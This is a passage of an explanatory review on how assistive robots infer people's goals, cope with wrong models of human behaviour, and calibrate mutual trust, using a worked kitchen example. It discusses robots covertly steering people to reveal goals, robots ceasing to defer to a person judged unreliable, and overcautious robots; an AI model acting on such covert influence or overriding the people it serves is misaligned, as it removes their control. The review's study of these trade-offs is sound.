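The robot can also choose its own actions so that the person's next move tells it more. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call a situation a *critical decision point* if different goals would lead the person to do different things next. They measure this by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

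$M(s,H) = Σ_{i<j} D(π_i(a|s,H), π_j(a|s,H))$

Here $π_i(a|s,H)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ next if their goal is $i$, given the situation $s$ and the history $H$, and $D$ is the distance between two sets of probabilities. If $M$ is above a chosen threshold, the situation is a critical decision point.

In their cooking example, the person might be making a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the remaining ingredients that both dishes need, because putting ingredients into the bowl or the pan would commit it to one dish. Once everything is on the table, the person has little left to do except put the kale in the bowl or the pan, which shows the robot which dish they are making.

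To find such actions, the robot compares sequences of four moves, much as BALI does. It scores each sequence by how many recipes its own actions would suit and how much the person's actions would change its estimate of the goal. Hindsight optimisation would also favour ingredients that suit both dishes, but it does not account for what the person's next move would reveal.

In simulations with thirty recipes averaging 18.7 steps, the pair wasted 0.70 steps with this method. They wasted 7.02 steps with a robot that tried to change its own beliefs as much as possible, and 11.0 with a Bayesian method that didn't try to draw out the person's goal. A version that ignored what had already happened wasted 9.46. The robot kept making some wrong guesses until about halfway through, so it probably avoided much of the waste by choosing actions that did no harm if the guess was wrong.

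The Bayesian method was designed for partners who act at the same time, and the researchers had to adapt it to taking turns, which may have weakened it. They also assumed that the person never changes goal and that the robot has the complete list of recipes. They ran only two case studies with a physical arm, and one of the researchers played the partner. The robot wasted one step on a smoothie and three on a parfait, where it fetched berries that the recipe didn't need. The other methods wasted between seven and ten steps.

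This lets the robot get information without asking, which suits someone who can't easily speak or is in the middle of a conversation. But it works partly because the robot takes over the tasks that don't commit the person to anything. Someone who hasn't decided between salad and stew may gather ingredients to give themselves time to think, and a robot that does this for them hurries them without saying so. The method can also work on people who don't want the robot to know their plans. Ghose and colleagues used it in a game of hide-and-seek, where it helped a robot catch a human-controlled hider sooner.

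### When a message is worth sending

Speech is more open, but it has a cost too. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, let a robot decide at every step whether to share something it knows, request something the person may know, or stay silent. The robot values a message by how much it would change someone's plan:

$R(share) = KL(plan after || plan before) - C$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two plans are the same and grows as they differ more. $C$ is the penalty for speaking. The plan is the person's when the robot shares information and the robot's own when it asks for information. Silence has a value of zero, so the robot speaks only if the message would change the plan by more than $C$.

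In the invented case where the robot moved the tea to the right cupboard, the woman goes to the left one with probability 0.9 if she wants tea and hasn't heard about the move. If the robot tells her, this falls to 0.1. The divergence is

$0.1 \ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 \ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.76$

With a penalty of 0.5 for sending it, the message is worth 1.26, so the robot should tell her. If she wants cereal, the news about the tea doesn't change where she goes, so the divergence is zero and the robot should keep quiet, even though her belief about the tea is still false.

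Like Favier and colleagues' planner, this rule keeps the robot from correcting false beliefs that don't matter. But it scores a message by how much it changes the person's plan, not by how much it improves the plan. Sending her to a different cupboard may score as highly as stopping her from picking up a hot pan. The robot shares only what it is sure of, but if it is confidently wrong about where the tea is, the false message will score as highly as a true one.

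Ying and colleagues first tested GOMA with simulated people. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks worked in separate rooms, couldn't see each other, and lost points if food went cold. The total penalty, including for messages, was 58.06 with GOMA and 65.05 with no communication. A robot that regularly gave updates and asked about progress did worse than a silent one, at 72.0.

In a household simulator called VirtualHome, GOMA helped the person finish in 20.08 steps on average, a speed-up of 55.8% over working alone. In one example, the robot had worked out that the person needed plates, and when it saw the person open the fridge, it told them the plates were on the coffee table. An assistant based on a language model gave less useful information. After someone asked for help finding a fork, it reported finding one but didn't mention other things it had seen that the person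 needed. This comparison dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about newer language models.

Twelve people also used the household simulator. They finished fastest with GOMA and rated it highest for helpfulness, understanding and useful messages. An assistant that volunteered random facts did no better than a silent one, apparently because people stopped paying attention to it. This is a safety problem for a home robot, because someone who has learned to ignore its messages may also ignore a warning about the hob. The tests did not use a physical robot, and GOMA had a list of possible goals from the start.

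### Learning to work together over many rounds

A person and a robot who live together can also learn each other's habits. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, asked how well a pair can do if they start with no shared understanding at all. The pair play a simple assistance game over and over, and the person may want something different each time she plays. The researchers measure the pair's *assistance regret*:

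$R_T = α \max_{π_H,π_A} Σ_t r_t(π_H,π_A) - Σ_t r_t$

The first sum is the total reward that the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned over $T$ rounds. The second is the reward the two partners actually earned. The researchers' algorithms bring the average regret towards zero for $α = 1 - 1/e$, which is about 0.63, so in the long run the partners are guaranteed at least 63% of the reward from the best fixed pair. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

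Learning can be slow. In the general version, total regret over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the pair need about 16 times as many rounds to halve their average regret. If they agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of her actions to strategies for the assistant, total regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and they need only about four times as many.

The guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too, which nobody in a kitchen will do. It also assumes that what the person wants in each round doesn't depend on earlier rounds, so it doesn't cover someone who gives up on soup because the robot got it wrong yesterday. The 63% is a share of the total reward and doesn't limit how bad a single round can be, so a robot could meet the guarantee over a thousand mornings and still pour hot stock over the person's hand on one of them.

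## What goes wrong when the model of the person is wrong

A robot uses its model of a person to infer their goal, adopt it and choose when to ask questions. If the model doesn't match how the person behaves, which researchers call *misspecification*, the robot can do every calculation correctly and still get the wrong answer. Some mismatch is unavoidable because nobody has a complete theory of human behaviour, so a builder needs to know which mismatches do serious harm and whether the robot can detect them.

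### More evidence, same mistake

If the woman in the invented kitchen can't reach the high shelf but the robot assumes she can, it will be too confident about what she is making. After she opens one cupboard, it puts the probability of soup at 0.89, just above the 0.87 threshold for acting without asking, and gets out the stock. With the right model of her reach, the probability is only 0.566, so getting out the stock is worth $3 × 0.566 - 2 = -0.30$, while asking would have been worth 0.60.

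Watching her for longer doesn't fix this. If she opens the low cupboard again and the robot treats that as independent evidence, its probability for soup rises to 0.98. A robot with the right model of her reaches only 0.63 and still asks.

The gap between the two robots' estimates becomes very large if she wants tea. Suppose each robot sees her open the low cupboard seven times and wait three times, with the same goal throughout. This is close to what the Boltzmann rule predicts for someone who wants tea and can't reach the shelf. The robot with the right model gives soup a probability of 0.03, because someone who wanted soup would hardly ever wait. The robot with the wrong model gives soup a probability above 0.999. Its model makes waiting about equally unlikely under either goal, so the pauses barely change its estimate, and each time she opens the cupboard counts as strong evidence for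 soup.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a robot can't replace its assumptions about how a person makes decisions with a model learned from her behaviour alone. The paper describes a person as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a *planner*, the process that turns what she wants into what she does. The robot sees only her policy $π = p(R)$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$ from it.

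Many different pairs produce the same policy. In the kitchen, each of these accounts predicts everything the woman does:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea | Sensibly, given what she can reach |
| Nothing at all | By a fixed habit that ignores what she wants |
| To do exactly what she is doing at each moment | By taking whatever action is most rewarding right now |
| To avoid exactly what she is doing at each moment | By taking whatever action is least rewarding right now |
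| To avoid tea | By doing what a sensible person would do if she wanted tea |

Any reward function can fit a person's behaviour, because you can pair it with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. More observation can't help, because this is true even if the robot knows what she would do in every possible situation. A robot that can't rule out any reward function also can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible robot could.

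Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that this rule favours the three strange accounts in the middle of the table over the sensible one. Those three need little more than a description of her behaviour, which any account has to contain. The sensible account also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. The last account is about as simple as the sensible one, because it differs only in reversing two signs. A robot that prefers simple explanations therefore can't tell someone who wants tea from someone who hates it and always plans badly.

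Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is more complex. They point out that people disagree about which choices are rational and may change their own answers when someone argues with them.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest addressing this problem by building into machines a minimal set of *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions that don't come from observation alone. People must share some of these, because they constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree. Assuming that people rarely choose the worst option available, for example, would rule out two of the accounts in the table. The Boltzmann rule is a much stronger assumption of the same kind.

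Evidence about how someone reaches a decision could also help identify their goals. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. If you could observe her reasoning, you could see whether she relied on the cards or Bob's manner, but you would still need to know what each part of that reasoning represented.

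A kitchen robot can ask the woman what she wants. Her answer is still behaviour rather than a direct view of her thoughts, so the robot has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. This modest assumption is usually correct, and the theorem is a poor reason to doubt that someone who asks for tea wants tea. It is, however, a good reason not to have a robot learn its model of people from nothing.

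### Mistakes that help and mistakes that mislead

If designers do build in assumptions, it matters how good they are. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested this with simulated people, because the researchers could not have known real people's true reward function or chosen their type of irrationality. They began with a perfect planner and altered one part at a time. Some simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, some were too optimistic, and some overestimated their control over chance events. Others chose somewhat randomly, following the Boltzmann rule.

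The main test used 20 small random worlds, each with ten states and 64 possible reward functions. The researchers measured *log loss*, the average of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the robot gave to the true reward function. When the robot had the right model of the person, it could infer the reward function better from a person with nearly any type of irrationality than from a perfectly rational one. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

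A person's inconsistent choices can reveal how strongly she prefers one option to another. If she always picks tea over coffee, a robot learns that she prefers tea but not by how much. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with $β = 1$ and picks tea 73% of the time, the robot can work out that tea is worth one point more to her than coffee.

A person's short-sightedness can also help a robot learn what she wants. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave the driver one of four reward functions and varied how many steps ahead she planned. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing about which one she had. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behavior differed between reward functions.

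| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability for the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.25 |

With four possible rewards, guessing gives a probability of 0.25.

These benefits depend on the robot having the right model. A robot that wrongly assumed a biased person was merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. The same happens in the invented kitchen. If the woman can't reach the shelf and is equally likely to want tea or soup, a robot that ignores her has an average log loss of 0.69. Watching her once lowers this to 0.64 if the robot has the right model, but raises it to 0.97 if it has the wrong one.

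A rough model was often enough. In many cases, when the robot knew the type of bias but not its strength, it did much better than with the noisy model. Even with the wrong formula for short-sightedness, it did better than with the noisy model. This suggests that, for a kitchen robot, knowing that a person may have trouble reaching is more important than knowing her reach to the centimetre.

All of these people were simulated, and each had one known bias, whereas a real person has several at once. It is also harder for a robot to learn the biases than to be told them. Chan and colleagues note that an earlier method for learning them, published by Rohin Shah and others in 2019, improved very little on the noisy model. Shah's group blamed the brittleness of their neural network.

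### How small an error is small enough

Chan and colleagues studied models of the wrong type. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether even a small error in a model of a person can lead to a large error in inferring what that person wants.

In the worst case, a small error in a robot's model of a person can make the robot badly wrong about what that person wants. Researchers have proved this for actions that vary continuously, like the force of a push. For any set of observations, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but wants something very different from what the robot infers. They construct this person by making the exact actions the robot saw far more likely than the model predicts, and leaving nearby actions unchanged. The range of affected actions is so narrow that the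 person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions.

Nobody is likely to behave like this. Hong and colleagues therefore add the condition that a person's choices respond smoothly to what they want, which they call log-concavity. If vanilla becomes less appealing relative to chocolate as the reward for chocolate rises, it must not become more appealing again as that reward rises further. Under this condition,

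$E[||\tilde{θ} - θ^*||^2] ≤ (2/c) E[KL(π^* || \tilde{π})]$

Here $θ^*$ is what the person wants, $\tilde{θ}$ is what the robot infers they want, $π^*$ is how the person acts, and $\tilde{π}$ is the robot's model of how they act. KL is the divergence that GOMA used to compare plans, and $c$ is a constant that depends on how sharply the person's choices respond to what they want. Halving the model's error halves the upper limit on the squared error in the robot's inference about what the person wants.

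The researchers tested this in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the robot had to infer where the player wanted to land. They recorded ten people playing and trained a network to imitate them. People tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot began with a model of a near-perfect pilot, and the researchers gradually mixed in the network's imitation of real players. The robot's estimate of the landing site improved as the model improved, and a small error in the model never led to a disastrous inference.

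This is encouraging for anyone working on human models, but the test was favourable. The model improved in a straight line towards the truth, and progress in real research is not that steady. Hong and colleagues also assume that perfect knowledge of how a person acts would reveal what the person wants, so their result doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. They acknowledge that some ordinary-looking navigation problems violate the smoothness condition. A designer who relied on the bound in such a problem could get a very bad inference without knowing it.

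The kitchen robot's error is large by this measure if the woman wants tea. The divergence between her real behaviour and the robot's model is then 1.86, compared with 0.05 if she wants soup. A builder who tested the robot only on people making soup would find almost nothing wrong with it.

More recent work studies people whose behaviour is still changing. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) analyses an algorithm that advises a person, and finds that even a correct model of the person becomes inaccurate as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what an observer can infer about the preferences of someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer knows only that the learner's average results approach those of the best fixed strategy, they cannot in general infer those preferences, because the learner may never show how they rank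 the options they reject.

That paper does get guarantees by assuming Boltzmann rationality, but it notes that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every action, which a learner is unlikely to know. *More Than Irrational* (2025) instead explains odd behaviour by imperfect memory, and infers the memory problem from what the person does. The paper notes that its model of memory is probably too simple for realistic people. These newer results let a robot represent more kinds of mistakes, but they still depend on making the right kind of assumption.

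### Options the person never had

The kitchen robot was wrong about the woman's choice set. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) study this kind of error on its own in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that thinks she also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

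In extreme cases, the robot learns the opposite of the truth. Suppose a woman wants to avoid a wet floor, but boxes block the dry route. She can cross either two metres of wet floor or four, and she chooses two. The robot doesn't account for the boxes or the four-metre route, so it infers that she could have stayed dry but preferred to get wet.

Suppose each metre of wet floor is worth -1 to someone who dislikes wet floors and +1 to someone who likes them. With equal priors and $β = 1$, the robot's conclusion about her preference depends on which routes it thinks she could have taken.

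| Routes the robot thinks she had | Probability that she wants to avoid the wet floor |
|---|---|
| 2 m or 4 m wet (correct) | 0.88 |
| Dry or 2 m wet | 0.12 |
| Dry, 2 m or 4 m wet | 0.50 |

A robot that believed the middle row might helpfully guide her through puddles.

Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of mistake in four simulated worlds with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path among those open to her, and the robot inferred how much she minded lava and long journeys. The researchers then measured *regret*, meaning how much worse the robot did than if it had known her real options. Each row of the table covers 24 cases.

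| The robot's list of her options | Could she choose the best path? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | -0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | -0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some added | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the typical mistake did no harm. The average in the last row is high because of a few very large regrets, the largest of which was 24.7. That is the only row where the person's choice can be the worst one on the robot's list, as in the middle row of the wet-floor table. A negative figure means the robot happened to do better with the wrong list than with the right one.

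The researchers suggest that designers should err towards a long list. The wet-floor example supports this, because adding the missing route returns the robot's estimate to 0.50. The kitchen is a counterexample, because the robot's error came entirely from a list that was too long. Reaching for the high shelf is attractive only to someone who wants tea, so including it makes the robot treat a choice of the low cupboard as evidence against tea. The kitchen robot became overconfident, whereas Freedman and colleagues found that robots with overlong lists tended to be underconfident.

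The researchers drew most of the lists at random, as they acknowledge, while real mistakes follow a pattern. They also tried one realistic bias, in which the person considered only paths that ended at the goal. This forced her through lava, which she could have avoided by never finishing. The robot thought she had considered not finishing, so it misread her badly (a regret of 0.67).

### Letting surprise lower confidence

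If a builder can't prevent every mismatch, the robot should at least notice some of them. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, do this by treating $β$ as the robot's confidence in its model. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of $β$ and updates them after each action:

$P(β|a) ∝ P(a|s,β)P(β)$

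High values of $β$ become more probable when a person does what the model predicts, and low values become more probable when they do something unexpected. Lower values spread the robot's prediction of where the person will go next over more of the room, so the robot gives them more space. The influence of a surprise fades over time, so the robot can regain confidence.

Sixteen people made 48 recorded walks across a room. The researchers replayed each walk in a simulation where a small flying robot had to cross the same space with an estimated collision risk of no more than 1%. They compared the adaptive robot with one that always had low confidence ($β = 0.05$) and one that always had high confidence ($β = 10$).

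When people walked straight to a known goal, all three robots did about equally well. When people stepped around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance, stayed farther away than the other two and arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal that wasn't on the robot's list, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

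Surprisingly, permanent low confidence wasn't the safest policy near the spill. This may be because a prediction spread over the whole room gives every spot a low probability, including the one the person is about to step on. The robot also estimated the risk of a whole path from its single most dangerous moment, which is optimistic, and relied on constant replanning to compensate. Because the walks were recordings, the tests don't show what would happen if people reacted to the robot.

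This method would give the kitchen robot only limited help. Suppose the robot still assumes full reach but gives equal probability to $β = 1$ and $β = 0$. After she opens the low cupboard once, it gives soup a probability of 0.74, where the original robot gave 0.89, so it asks. But if it doesn't ask and she opens the cupboard again, the probability of soup rises to 0.88 and it acts. Its confidence in its model has also risen, from 0.50 to 0.79, because wanting soup explains her behaviour so well. The method detects a mismatch only when none of the robot's explanations fits, so it misses the dangerous case in which a wrong explanation fits.

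### Corrections the robot does not understand

The same idea can stop a robot from learning the wrong lesson when someone corrects it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a cup too close to a person, who pushes the arm away. The robot's model doesn't include distance from people. But the push also moves the arm a little closer to the table, so the robot infers that she wants it to stay near the table.

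Bobu and colleagues have the robot ask whether the push was an efficient way to produce that result. If she had wanted the arm nearer to the table, she would have pushed it straight down. They estimate

$β = k/(2(||u||^2 - ||u^*||^2))$

where $u$ is the push she gave, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot knows about, and $k$ is the number of directions in which the push can act. Suppose $k$ is 7 and her squared effort was 10. If the gentlest push would have taken 9.5, $β$ is 7 and the robot learns from the correction. If it would have taken only 2, $β$ is 0.44, and the robot concludes that she probably meant something else and learns very little.

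In one study, 12 people each corrected a real robot arm during four household tasks. In the two tasks where the robot's model didn't include the feature that needed correcting, the cautious robot had significantly lower regret than one that learned from every push. In the other two, its caution made no significant difference. People also reported that the cautious robot made fewer unwanted changes to parts of the task it had been doing correctly.

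The robot still doesn't learn what the person was trying to tell it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a follow-up that also covers demonstrations, stresses that this method reduces unintended learning but can't supply the missing concept. The arm will keep coming too close to people until a designer gives it a way to represent its distance from them.

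Someone with a tremor may push inefficiently even when correcting something the robot understands. The robot would then learn less from the people who most need its help, unless it first calibrates the method to each person. The study couldn't show this problem because its 12 participants were all between 18 and 30, and most had technical backgrounds.

An action may also look surprising because of a camera error. Ghose and colleagues, whose robot arranges situations that draw out a person's goal, leave errors in perceiving people's behaviour to future work. A robot that can't distinguish a perception error from a strange choice will sensibly lower its confidence in either case, but it can't determine whether to ask the person a question or check its camera.

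### Keeping several models

The kitchen robot went wrong because it considered only one possibility for how far she could reach. Estimating her goal and ability together, as described earlier, helps even if the robot gives a limit a low probability. With a prior of 5% for the limit, the probability of soup is 0.86 after she opens the low cupboard once. This is slightly below the threshold, so the robot asks.

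If the robot kept watching instead, a second opened cupboard would raise the probability it gives to soup to 0.96. But after the ten observations described earlier, seven opened cupboards and three pauses, that probability falls to 0.31. The robot that was certain the person had full reach ended above 0.999 on the same evidence. The less certain robot can eventually use the evidence to find the right explanation because that explanation is on its list.

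This approach takes a lot of computation. Ten goals, ten sets of beliefs, ten levels of ability and five values of $β$ make 5,000 combinations, and the robot has to calculate how likely each action is under each one. Fisac and colleagues suggest a compromise that needs less computation, in which the robot uses one set of estimates for as long as it predicts well and re-estimates it when confidence drops. But confidence may not drop when it should, as in the kitchen example.

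Considering more models of the person also leaves the robot less certain, so it will ask more often. If none of the models is correct, the robot can still become confident in a wrong one.

### Asking and stopping

When someone does something that the robot thought impossible, at least one of its assumptions must be wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on a safe default behaviour. This is a good rule, but Boltzmann models rarely give any action zero probability, so the builder has to decide how low a probability should trigger the default. One reasonable test is whether random choice would have predicted the person's recent actions better than any of the robot's models of the person.

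Stopping isn't always safe. If a robot freezes while carrying a pan of hot stock or steadying someone as she stands up, it could cause a burn or a fall. Its builder therefore has to choose a fallback for each activity, such as setting the pan down before asking what the person wants.

A robot can use questions to do more than choose between its existing hypotheses. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who neglect part of a task when they demonstrate it. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup might pay attention to a laptop and forget the cup's height above the table. The robot identifies the neglected features and asks for more demonstrations that focus on them.

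It then gives every feature its own value of $β$. For the first demonstrations, the neglected features get a low value, so the robot doesn't read carelessness about height as a preference. The targeted demonstrations get a separate set of values, because the person was paying attention to different things. But the robot can ask only about features it can represent. If it asks whether someone would like tea or soup, it won't learn that she wants cocoa unless she can say so and it can use the answer.

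Designers can also try to change the person's behaviour to fit the model. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to be short-sighted when they demonstrate a task, because this can reveal more about what they want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes teaching people to compare short clips of behaviour in the way that the learning program assumed. In a gridworld, the program still often failed to recover a reward function that led to near-optimal behaviour. Adding synthetic comparisons helped, so the failures were partly due to a lack of suitable data. Training might be reasonable for a factory worker who teaches robots every day, but a woman with a bad shoulder shouldn't need it to get a robot's help with a cup of tea.

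### Robots too timid to help

All of these repairs make the robot less certain of its predictions, and this can go too far. Fisac and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety and *liveness*, the robot's ability to get anything done. A robot that gives some probability to a person being anywhere in the room, and is allowed no risk at all, can never move. Their 1% limit on risk avoids this, but somebody has to choose the limit, and a risk that is acceptable for a light flying robot may not be acceptable for one carrying boiling water.

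In the kitchen example, an unnecessary question loses 0.25 on a morning when soup really has a probability of 0.95, because getting out the stock is worth 0.85 and asking is worth 0.60. On the morning with the bad shoulder, asking was worth 0.90 more than acting. If these were the only two kinds of morning, always asking would be better on average than always acting when the robot's model was wrong more than about 22% of the time.

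That percentage falls as mistakes become more serious, so a robot that uses the same confidence threshold for getting out a bowl and pouring hot stock will be annoyingly cautious with the bowl, dangerously quick to pour the stock, or both.

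## How far person and robot should trust each other

When the robot in the invented kitchen asks the woman what she is making, it has to decide how far to rely on her answer, and she has to decide whether to let it pour the hot stock. Trust in either direction is *calibrated* when reliance on a partner matches how reliable that partner is, and *overtrust* is relying on a partner more than that. According to *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), people who trust a robot too little disengage or check work that needs no checking, while people who trust it too much can end up in danger.

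Most of the research is about people trusting robots. In *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla (2020) object to this one-sided focus and propose that a robot should track both the person's trust in it and its own trust in the person as they work together.

### When the robot trusts the person too much

A robot that uses the Boltzmann rule assumes that the person it works with mostly chooses well, and a robot that obeys commands assumes that the person knows what they are asking for. A robot trusts the person too much if it assumes that they are competent in everything they do and well informed whenever they give an instruction.

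Suppose she tells the robot that the hob is off and asks it to put a plastic tray there. The robot can't tell from where it stands, so before she spoke it gave even odds. Putting the tray down is worth +1 if the hob is off and -20 if it is on. If she is right about such things with probability $r$, obeying her is worth

$r - 20(1-r) = 21r - 20$

Obeying is worth more than zero only if $r$ is above 0.95. It is worth 0.58 when $r = 0.98$ and -3.2 when $r = 0.80$. The robot could also go and look before acting. If looking reduces the payoff by 0.1, it is still better than obeying without looking unless she is right more than 99.5% of the time.

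A person's reliability changes over the day. A robot that learned a reliability score of 0.98 from her mornings will be wrong to use it at midnight, when she is exhausted. If she is confused, she may ask for a tablet that she took an hour ago, in the same words and with the same sincerity as the first time. A tremor makes her movements a poor guide to what she wants, while her words remain a good one. A robot with a single score for her would therefore trust her too much in some of these cases or too little in others.

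A malicious user may look perfectly competent. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond alignment* that people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions, and argue for several layers of context-aware safeguards. Milder dishonesty is common. Diana, Hortensius and Kret point out in *Can Robots Trust Us?* that people frequently cheat even in simple interactions, so designers shouldn't assume that people always try to tell a robot the truth.

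### Learning who is reliable

A robot can estimate someone's reliability from how their earlier advice turned out. Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019), in *Would a robot trust you?*, gave the humanoid robot Pepper this ability and tested it with a game from child psychology. A person put a sticker on one of two marked positions and told Pepper where to look. The person was either a helper, who always told the truth, or a tricker, who always lied. For six rounds Pepper followed the advice without judging it and recorded what it found.

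Pepper then built a small probability model of that person, linking what the person believed, what they said, what the robot believed and what it should do. When a known helper pointed to a position, the model assigned a probability of 0.65 to searching there. For a known tricker it assigned 0.35, so Pepper searched the other position. A second version of the software, meant to reason like a younger child, assumed that people believed whatever they said. It assigned 0.65 in both cases, so the tricker misled it.

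Six rounds are enough to distinguish people who always help from people who always lie, but real partners differ less in reliability and are harder to tell apart. Someone who is right 80% of the time has a 26% chance of a perfect record over six rounds, and someone who is right 95% of the time has about the same chance of making at least one mistake. Vinanzi and colleagues say that estimating the person's belief lets the robot tell a trick from an honest error. Their trials included only helpers and trickers, so they didn't test this on people who make honest errors, the case that matters most in a home.

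Pepper also needed a starting point for strangers, and it made one out of its memories of other people. The software gives each remembered event an importance

$v = |I(ε) - H(E)|/(Δt + 1)$

where $I(ε)$ is how surprising the event was, $H(E)$ is the average surprise across that person's record and $Δt$ is how long ago it happened. Counting only whether each round was helpful, one trick among ten rounds carries 3.32 bits of surprise against an average of 0.47. It stands out about nine times as much as any of the nine helpful rounds. The software copies the more surprising memories and drops the least important ones. It then samples five episodes from what remains, adds a mirror image of each with the sticker in the other position, and trains a model of the stranger on all ten.

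In simulations, a robot that had met mostly people who tricked it tended to distrust the next person. Vinanzi and colleagues wanted this outcome, which they call a "firm but changeable prejudice". They compare the robot to infants, who, according to one theory, learn from their early care whether the world is dependable.

Hebert Azevedo-Sa and colleagues proposed a more specific model of trust in 2021. It describes each task by the abilities it requires and each partner by a probability distribution over those abilities. Trust is the probability that the partner's abilities exceed the requirements, and each success or failure updates the distribution. A robot using this model could trust the woman completely to know where she keeps the tea, but very little to read the small print on a medicine label. The researchers used an online experiment to check the model's predictions of people's trust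 in robots, but tested robots' trust in people only in simulation.

*Biomimetic Approach to Designing Trust-Based Robot-to-Human Object Handover* uses a simpler method for factory work, computing the robot's trust in a co-worker as a weighted sum of the co-worker's performance and faults. The paper stresses that this value is a computational stand-in and not real trust. A weighted sum doesn't record why a fault happened, so the robot could lower its trust in a worker who fumbles a part because the robot held it out badly.

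In 2026 Sharmita Dey, a robotics researcher at ETH Zurich, and her colleagues argued in *Science Robotics* that robots should learn together with the people around them, which includes judging how far to trust those people. In Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* (2026), an interview about the proposal, Dey says that robots must remember successes, failures and the user's preferences, and that trust develops from this history and is not fixed. The interview does not include a method for computing trust.

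### Whether a robot should score people

A robot that keeps reliability scores is ranking the people it lives with, which can seem unfair because some of them will rank low for being old or ill. Pepper's prejudice adds a second unfairness, because a stranger starts with a bad score for what other people did.

Low scores can also take control away from people. In the off-switch example, the robot did better by ignoring the woman once her error rate passed 0.4. If the robot overestimates her error rate, it will stop deferring to her when it shouldn't, and may never discover its mistake. Pepper could see where the sticker was whether or not it took the advice, but a kitchen robot that ignores an instruction usually doesn't learn what would have happened if it had obeyed.

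However, a robot without scores still has to assume how reliable people are. It will hand the confused woman her second tablet if it assumes that everyone is reliable, and it will pester and overrule people who know what they are doing if it assumes that nobody is.

The objection seems strongest when it concerns what a robot might do with a low score, and a builder can limit that. In the hob example, the robot could look at the hob instead of judging the person, so her score was almost irrelevant. A low score could lead the robot to check or ask a question, and to refuse only where a mistake would be serious and it can't check. The builder can also keep a separate score for each kind of claim, let the person see and correct it, and exempt the word "stop" from scoring. This fits with Dey's view of blame. When an interaction goes wrong, she would first assume that the robot failed to understand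 the person, because robots lack the social common sense that people bring to a new partner.

This policy takes little effort when a camera can answer the question, but much more when the question is whether the woman really wants the salt. Vinanzi and colleagues' informants were playing assigned roles, so the results can't show how the policy would affect a person with dementia.

### Following a robot that has already failed

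*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Paul Robinette and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on people overtrusting robots. A robot first guided each participant to a meeting room, and did this badly for half of them. Smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm went off. When participants came out, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by.

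All 26 participants followed the robot. Those who had seen it fail minutes earlier were no more cautious than the rest. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still didn't leave by the door they knew.

Only about 13 people were in the group that saw the robot fail, so the result is compatible with as many as a fifth of people in general refusing to follow it. The participants may also have guessed that no researcher would send them into a real fire. But people could place the same undeserved trust in a household robot, since they may assume that nobody would sell a dangerous one.

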